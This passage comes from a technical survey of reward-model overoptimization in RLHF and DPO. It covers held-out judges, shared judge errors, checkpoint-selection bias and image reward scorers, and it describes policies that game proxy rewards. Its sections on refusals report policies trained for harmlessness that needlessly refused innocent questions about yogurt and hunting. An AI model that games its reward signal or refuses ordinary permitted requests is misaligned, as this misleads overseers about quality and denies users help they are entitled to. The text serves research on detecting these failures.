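The limit from *K* is the most that a change of that size can raise the mean of a normal distribution. The limit from *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. Even someone who knew exactly how good each response was could only choose the best relevant one, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that square root by about 41%, ignoring *p*. The practical advice is to let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because moving the policy further risks overoptimization and moving it less leaves some of the information in the data unused.

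To test this, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gold model's scores and fit better than the alternatives they tried. The result held for best-of-n and for a calculation that reweights sampled responses by their scores. As in the original study, however, the same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final responses.

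Developers can also collect new labels during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. If α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances sum to the total distance *d*, then under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into *k* rounds should add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. These assumptions may be too optimistic, since Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

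### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO on human-labeled pairs has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, yet quality can still rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. IPO penalizes departures from a fixed implicit margin in either direction, while SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. The paper tested policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and ran each combination of size and loss with seven values of β, which here again means DPO's penalty strength.

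Win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell as policies diverged further from the starting model. With a weak penalty, policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest policies moved furthest from the starting model and declined almost at once, while the largest ones trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates about twice as closely as a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well as their formula.

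Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit accuracy had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics did not reveal its decline. The win rate again rose before it fell as the chosen completions' log-probability dropped, so some likelihood displacement accompanied improvement.

Their explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally probable at the start, and the dataset contains two labels that rank the first two answers in opposite orders. DPO's loss is lowest when those two answers are equally probable. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore has the same loss as one with 1%, 1% and 98%, although no label involves the third answer. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses shifted substantial probability to sequences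 not in the data.

Several later papers report a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold reward model supplied the labels, and existing methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data, then declined as the divergence grew. *RePO* (2025) studied a method that has no reference model, so it plotted the average implicit margin instead of the divergence. Gao and colleagues' curve still matched GPT-4 win rates for 8- and 9-billion-parameter policies.

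*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows why the loss is a poor guide to a policy's position on the curve. It compares DPO runs with β at 0.01 and 0.02. From the end of the first pass through the data, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the run with the lower β had 2.9 to 4.1 times the divergence. One would expect a ratio of about four, because halving β doubles the change in log-probabilities needed for the same implicit margin, and for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change.

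*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the decline in DPO as a different phenomenon, overfitting to the training pairs, because no reward model scores new answers during training. But memorization alone doesn't easily explain a decline that starts after a quarter of the data, when the policy has seen no pair twice. If a policy did decline because it overfit human-labeled pairs, a reward model that took no part in making those pairs would have no special tendency to overrate it. This reasoning doesn't apply to pairs that a reward model labeled or selected.

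### Picking and reporting with the same scores

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score introduces a simpler bias, even when the judge has no systematic errors. Suppose 20 checkpoints of a run are equally good, and chance differences in their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest average will then be about 0.19 too high, and someone who picks that checkpoint and reports the same average will report an improvement that doesn't exist. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* acknowledges such a problem in its fitted trends, since the gold model that rated the checkpoints also determined which counted as a policy's best. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes the bias but requires extra prompts.

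Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, studied the same problem for judges that give a different score each time they rate the same answer, as generative judges often do. Picking the answer with the highest average rating and reporting that same average gives a score that is too high. Shah and Li instead use separate ratings for selection and evaluation. With three ratings per answer, they pick a winner using the first two and record its third rating, then repeat this with each of the other ratings held out and average the three results.

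The average is an unbiased estimate of the judge's expected score for winners picked with two ratings instead of three. Shah and Li proved that with *K* ratings per answer and no further information about the judge's noise, an unbiased estimate exists only for selection that uses fewer than *K* ratings. Evaluating selection with all *K* requires rating the winner once more, which is easy if the judge is still available.

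Removing the bias can make the estimate noisier. For normally distributed ratings with variance σ², the worst-case mean squared error of the holdout estimate shrinks in proportion to σ²/√*K*, compared with σ²/*K* for the best methods that allow some bias. With two equally good answers and 16 ratings each, the holdout estimate has an error of about 0.118σ², while reporting the higher average has an error of 0.063σ². With 64 ratings each, the errors are 0.044σ² and 0.016σ². But in a simulation that picked the best of four answers drawn from a pool of eight equally good ones, the holdout estimate had the smaller error, 0.045 against 0.080 for the biased estimate. If a small fixed number of ratings is used for selection and the rest for evaluation, the holdout error also shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, provided the ratings have a limited range.

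The method requires independent ratings. Shah and Li simulated a judge whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4, with part of the error repeating whenever the judge rated the same answer. The estimate was 0.04 too high when the repeated part made up 10% of the variance, and 0.24 too high when it made up 80%. An ordinary reward model is the extreme case because it always gives the same text the same score, so its whole error repeats and a second rating adds no information. All the experiments used simulated ratings. Even an unbiased estimate of a judge's expected score can differ from what people think of the answers.

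### What the training score is good for

The training reward model's score is still the most direct check that optimization works. If the average score on held-out prompts hasn't moved after thousands of steps of training to raise it, the learning rate, the reward pipeline or the answer format is probably at fault. A score that rises on the training prompts but not on new ones suggests memorization. Another judge's score is a less clear check, since it could stay flat even when optimization works if the two models score answers differently.

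There is also some reason to trust the score as a guide to quality while the policy has barely moved. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested this with human ratings instead of a gold reward model. They took fixed sets of texts and gave more weight to those with higher proxy scores, which is what the penalized objective does in its ideal solution. At a small divergence *D*, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

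$$A\sqrt{D}+B\,D,\qquad A=\sqrt2\;\mathrm{corr}(q,r)\;\mathrm{SD}(q)$$

where *q* is the human rating and *r* the proxy score. The coefficient *A* depends on how strongly the two are correlated, and *B* describes how the gain bends as the weighting gets stronger. In the example with the poems, the correlation is 0.71, so *A* is 1 and *B* is zero. At a divergence of 0.1, quality rises by 0.32 and the score by 0.63.

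Choi and colleagues used ratings of summaries, translations and stories to estimate both coefficients from 30% of the texts and predict the gains on the other 70%. In one test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. The predictions were more accurate than those from *A* alone or from a measure of how consistent the raters were. But they only checked divergences up to 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 from even choosing the better of two completions. In a small DPO experiment, scored by a reward model, the policy achieved only about half of the ideal gain at the same divergence.

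True reward can also fall while the model is still close to its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second flawed reward, which overrates a bad output that the starting policy already produces often. True reward then falls from the beginning, because the easiest way to raise the score is to produce more of that output. With one optimization method, true reward dropped from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy reward reached 0.87. Before training, developers can look for such errors by having people rate a sample of the starting model's answers and checking that the highest-scoring ones are better.

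You can't tell from a rising training score how much of the gain is real or whether quality has already peaked, since Gao and colleagues' proxy scores kept rising after the peak. The score also isn't a fair basis for comparing policies trained with different reward models. Suppose two reward models have independent errors of the kind in the poem example, and each picks the best of 16 poems. Both picks are actually 1.25 points better than average, but each reward model scores its own pick 2.50 points above average and the other's only 1.25.

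## Judging with a reward model kept out of training

The two reward models in the last example scored each other's picks correctly only because their errors were independent. A held-out reward model can correct the training reward model's score only where their errors differ, and reward models built from similar networks and trained on similar labels share many errors.

### Degrees of independence

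A held-out judge can share almost everything with the training reward model or very little. The table lists the checks roughly from least to most independent. "Base model" here means the network that developers fine-tuned to make the reward model.

| What differs from the training reward model | Errors it can expose | Errors the two probably share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Nearly everything learned from the labels and the base model |
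| Preference pairs, taken from a separate half of the same dataset | Quirks of particular pairs | The labelers' habits and the gaps in the dataset |
| Base model | Misreadings that come from one network's pretraining | The labelers' habits and the gaps in the dataset |
| Base model and dataset | Habits of one group of labelers | Tastes that most labelers have, such as a liking for long answers |
| Kind of check: people, or tasks with verifiable answers | Errors common to reward models | With people, whatever also misleads people. Verifiable tasks miss whatever they don't test |

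The order isn't strict, because changing either the labels or the base model achieves little when most of a reward model's errors come from the other.

A reward model from a different developer may still have been trained on some of the same data as the policy it judges. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) compared their reward models with a public one, which its developers had built on DeBERTa and fine-tuned on a large collection that includes Anthropic's preference data. If this model judged a policy trained on Anthropic's data, it would have a different base model but some of the same labels.

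### Two halves of one dataset

Bai and colleagues ran an early full test of a held-out judge by splitting their comparisons in half to check robustness. They trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. In one set of runs, they trained policies of all seven sizes against the 52-billion-parameter model from the first half. In another, they trained each policy against a model of its own size. All seven models from the second half then scored every policy throughout training, giving 49 evaluations per set.

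In every case, the training model's scores and the test model's scores agreed closely at first and later separated, with the test model's scores lower. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in most detail, they separated after about 150,000 training samples. In the poem example, by contrast, a gap opens immediately, because the second model's gain is half of the first's however hard one selects. The early agreement in Bai and colleagues' runs suggests that the two models' errors were at first either small or shared. The errors that separated the scores came later, when the policy was writing text that scored higher than most of the training data.

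Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Larger test models also showed bigger differences between policies, so a small test model can make a real difference look negligible.

The same crowdworkers, following the same instructions, produced both halves of the data, and mostly the same 52-billion-parameter models wrote the replies. Both halves could therefore share blind spots, so Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive. The policies were limited to 32 tokens per reply in these runs, compared with 128 in the others. That left little room for padding, so the gap between the scores might have been wider with longer answers.

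Go and colleagues used a similar split with best-of-n. They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used the first to pick from up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. The gap between the two models' scores for the chosen answers widened as the number of answers grew. They repeated the test with a reward model they designed, in which a language model rates each answer on 13 qualities, such as readability and factuality, and a logistic regression combines the ratings. The scores from two of these models, fitted to separate data, stayed much closer together.

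This shows that the design depends little on which comparisons are used for training. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because both models get their ratings from the same language model. If that model overrates confident answers, so do both reward models, and their scores still agree. To find out whether the picks were better, Go and colleagues had Claude 2 compare each answer picked from a set of 16 with a random answer from the same set. On Anthropic's data, picks made with their design won 74% of the time, and picks made with an ordinary reward model built on the same network won 59%. On a second dataset, SHP, the figures were 58% and 56%, with standard errors of about four points, so the advantage practically disappeared.

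### Checking the scores against people

Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, and they did this for their final models. The crowdworkers' choices showed a clear improvement, but it was much smaller than the improvement predicted by converting the preference model's scores to Elo ratings.

Part of this gap arose because the preference model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations in which the tested models wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues applied the preference model to the crowdworkers' conversations, they removed a significant part of the gap. Counting only which reply scored higher, not by how much, made no significant difference.

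The preference model in this comparison had also trained the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how close a held-out model would have come to the crowdworkers. A gap between a judge and people can come from the prompts as well as from the judge, as the experiment shows, so the judge and the people have to rate the same completions.

### When two judges share errors

The poem example can be extended to judges with related errors. As before, quality and errors all have a variance of 1, and the first judge scores its pick of 16 poems 2.50 above average. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second judge's average error on a poem that the first scored at *s*₁ is

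$$\mathbb{E}[e_2\mid s_1]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e_2,s_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_1)}\,s_1=\frac{\rho}{2}\,s_1$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the second judge overrates the winning poem by about 0.62, scoring it 1.87 above average when it is really 1.25 better. The held-out score is therefore inflated by half as much as the first judge's. With a correlation of 0.9, the second judge's score would be 2.37, so the two judges would almost agree, and both scores would be nearly double the true gain.

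The correlation between the judges' scores doesn't reveal how much error they share. Scores can correlate at 0.75 because the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, or because the errors are independent but have a third of the variance. Telling these cases apart requires human labels. Suppose each judge disagrees with the label on 25% of pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6% of pairs, so if both were wrong on 15%, that would suggest shared error. Some of the overlap would come from wrong labels, though, because a wrong label can count against both judges.

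Averaging several held-out judges doesn't remove this bias. If the errors of four judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward model's, each judge gives the winning poem 1.87 on average, and so does their mean. Averaging reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. For *k* judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

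$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With ρ at 0.5, four judges lower it from 1 to 0.625, and no number of judges can lower it below 0.5.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied such ensembles as a defence against overoptimization. Some ensembles combined models from different pretraining runs, while others combined models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. Neither kind eliminated overoptimization, because all the members made similar errors on some types of answer. A judge that differs from the training reward model only in its fine-tuning seed is therefore a weak check, and an ensemble of such judges is not much stronger.

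Shared errors can also come from the training data when a language model wrote or labeled it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined judges related to the model that generated a policy's training data in one of three ways: the two were the same model, one descended from the other, or both belonged to one model family. In all three cases, the judges tended to favour policies trained on data from the related model. If GPT-4 labels the training pairs, for example, it is not a held-out judge of the resulting policy, and another model trained on GPT-4's verdicts is only a little more independent. Go and colleagues chose Claude 2 as their judge to avoid this problem, because GPT-3.5 had supplied the ratings for one version of their reward model.

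### Refusing a question about yogurt

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used a method they call MAESTRO to train a policy to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The rewards came from two small reward models trained on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's data. After training, they rescored the stored answers of their policy and several rival methods, using a different reward model for each objective than the one used in training.

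On prompts from Anthropic's dataset, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, and the held-out one gave them negative scores. This affected every method that Lee and colleagues compared, so the fault was in the reward model and not in one way of optimizing against it. (The margin between a refusal and a plain answer to the yogurt question would be better evidence than the sign of a single score.)

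Bai and colleagues had a similar problem early in the project that produced this data. Their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team blames how it collected harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two, so the data showed what to avoid but little of what an excellent answer to a sensitive request looks like. Policies could easily score well by refusing. A reward model trained on a separate half of the same data would have learned from the same one-sided comparisons, and might well have rewarded the yogurt refusal too.

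For a clean comparison, Lee and colleagues use BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts they describe as genuinely harmful, so that refusing is correct. One of their examples is a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the policy refused to answer, although hunting is a legal pastime in many places. Leaving out the prompts on which the judges disagree may rank methods more fairly, but it also hides needless refusals, which users would notice immediately.

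The policy trained with MAESTRO stayed ahead under the held-out judges. Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a policy to produce answers that match target scores written in the prompt, fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the training reward models instead of the qualities they were supposed to measure. But on BeaverTails it had also offered the poorest range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness under those same reward models, so fitting them too closely can explain only part of the result.

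### Image models and their scorers

Image reward models allow a more complete comparison because several are public and researchers often report their scores side by side. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same image generator on different reward models and scored each copy with all of them. PickScore, ImageReward and the two versions of HPS predict which image people would prefer, while CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

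| Reward used in training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 0.207 | −6.44 | −0.52 | 0.239 |
| PickScore | 24.03 | 0.301 | 3.71 | 1.13 | 0.273 |
| HPSv2.1 | 23.06 | 0.360 | 7.12 | 1.21 | 0.268 |
| HPSv3 | 22.28 | 0.304 | 8.75 | 0.83 | 0.266 |
| ImageReward | 22.33 | 0.303 | 4.78 | 1.51 | 0.266 |
| CLIPScore | 22.27 | 0.268 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.314 |

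Each scorer gives the highest score to the generator trained on it, so a fair comparison of two generators has to exclude both of their training scorers. For the generators trained on PickScore and HPSv2.1, the remaining scorers disagree. HPSv3 and ImageReward rank the HPSv2.1 generator higher, while CLIPScore ranks the PickScore generator higher. HPSv3's ranking is doubtful evidence here, because HPSv3 is a later version of HPSv2.1 and some of the same researchers made both.

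All five generators also scored higher than the starting model under every scorer, which is fairly good evidence of real improvement. However, the scorers could share a bias. Saini and colleagues note that many of their images have more saturated colours than the starting model's, and attribute this to the reward favouring such colours. If the other scorers also give higher scores to saturated colours, their scores would rise for the same reason.

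In another run, Saini and colleagues used a scorer that predicts how attractive an image is. It rates the image without the prompt, so the reward did not encourage images to match the prompt.

| Updates | Aesthetic score (training) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −0.49 | 0.239 | −6.58 |
| 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | −5.90 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −1.27 | 0.123 | −6.28 |
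| 150 | 9.53 | 18.58 | −1.48 | 0.107 | −6.76 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −1.56 | 0.099 | −6.71 |

The aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore fell throughout. HPSv3 was slightly above its starting value for the first half of the run and finished only 0.13 below it, although Saini and colleagues write that every other evaluator collapsed. In a run of the same length trained on PickScore, HPSv3 rose by almost 10 points, so it can respond to training. Someone using HPSv3 as the only held-out judge of the aesthetic run would have concluded that training had changed little.

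A held-out reward model can still reveal overoptimization when it is closely related to the one used in training. When Saini and colleagues continued the HPSv2.1 run from 100 to 200 updates, the HPSv2.1 score kept rising while the HPSv3 score fell.

The damage can be harder to see than in the aesthetic run. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that it is easy to notice when the reward covers one narrow feature, such as whether an image's lettering is correct. But with a scorer like PickScore, which rates the whole image, a generator can move away from what it learned in pretraining while its images still look plausible.

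### Reading a disagreement

When a held-out judge shows a smaller gain than the training reward model, or a loss, the cause may be overoptimization. But the two models may also reward different qualities, or the held-out judge may be too weak to detect the improvement.

Scoring the starting model's completions with both judges before training helps separate these causes. Lee and colleagues did this with their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models, using answers from a model that had not been optimized for either. On Anthropic's prompts, the two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A helpfulness judge would therefore give lower scores to a policy trained for harmlessness from the start of training, even without overoptimization. If two judges agree before training and diverge later, as in Bai and colleagues'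 runs, overoptimization is a more likely explanation, though training can also lead a policy to produce answers on which two sound judges disagree because they weight qualities differently.

An easy test, such as ranking good human-written answers above the starting model's, can reveal a weak judge. If a judge fails, its scores for the trained policy mean little. If it passes, the size of the gain it measures can still mislead. Suppose both judges in the poem example have independent errors and are calibrated on ordinary poems, which means halving all their scores. The first judge then gives its pick a lead of 1.25, which is correct, while the second gives it only 0.62. If the second judge's errors had a variance of 4, calibration would divide its scores by five and the lead would shrink to 0.25. Calibration lowers each judge's scores to allow for that judge's own noise, but the first judge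 selected the poem, so the selection didn't inflate the second judge's score. A smaller gain from a held-out judge therefore doesn't prove that the training reward model exaggerated. A negative gain is much harder to explain this way.

The easiest next step is to read the completions on which the judges differ most. In the yogurt case, reading one answer would be enough. When reading doesn't settle the matter, people can compare the trained policy's completions with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. They also need to label some prompts on which the judges agree, because the errors the judges share occur there. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 prompts.

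| Judges' verdicts | Prompts | People prefer the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the trained policy | 600 | 390 |
| Only the training reward model favours it | 200 | 80 |
| Only the held-out judge favours it | 50 | 25 |
| Both favour the starting model | 150 | 45 |

The trained policy's win rate is 80% under the training reward model and 65% under the held-out judge. People prefer it on 540 of the 1,000 prompts, or 54%. An evaluator who collected human labels only for the 250 prompts where the two judges disagree, and trusted the judges on the rest, would get 70.5%, which is further from 54% than the held-out judge's 65%. Labeling a random sample of all 1,000 prompts would avoid this mistake.

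Human comparisons show which completion people prefer, and therefore which judge better predicts their choices. They can't show whether a confident answer is true if the labelers have no way to check it. Tasks with verifiable answers are better for testing correctness. For example, a short script can check whether every sentence of a poem about goldfish starts with g. Neither reward models nor labeler fatigue can affect the result, but the script doesn't measure whether the poem is good.

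### How a held-out judge stops being held out

A judge is no longer held out once its scores have been used to help choose the policy. Suppose 20 checkpoints differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's bias towards or against each checkpoint has the same spread. The top-scoring checkpoint will score about 0.26 above average but be only about 0.13 better. Scoring it again on new prompts removes the luck of the first set but not the judge's bias, which carries over to the new prompts, so measuring the gain without that bias requires another judge.

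Saini and colleagues made all their design decisions on 64 prompts, then repeated the main comparison on 136 others, which guards against a lead that depends on a lucky set of prompts. Their method stayed ahead of a rival called Flow-GRPO, with a PickScore of 23.75 against 23.52. For some runs, they also reported an earlier checkpoint, the last one before any held-out scorer fell clearly below its previous best. They fixed this rule before looking at the numbers and applied it on a separate set of prompts. Under the rule, the ImageReward run stopped at a lower training score, 1.17 instead of 1.51. Because the held-out scores determined the checkpoint, good held-out scores there would no longer be independent evidence. The main results use the last checkpoint, without this selection.

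Choosing one of 20 checkpoints is much weaker optimization than training. The choice carries at most 4.3 bits of information about the judge's preferences, whereas a training run may use hundreds of thousands of its scores. But that information accumulates when a developer uses the same judge to choose the learning rate, the data mixture and the stopping point. It is safer to use one reward model for training, a second for these decisions, and a third only for the final comparison. Because Lee and colleagues had stored their policies' completions, they could apply new judges after training. Anyone with stored completions can do the same, even with reward models built after the policy was trained.

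If ArmoRM chose the preference pairs used to train the starting model, it is not a held-out judge of the final policy, even if the latest round used other data. Developers therefore also need to trace the starting model's training data before calling a judge held out.
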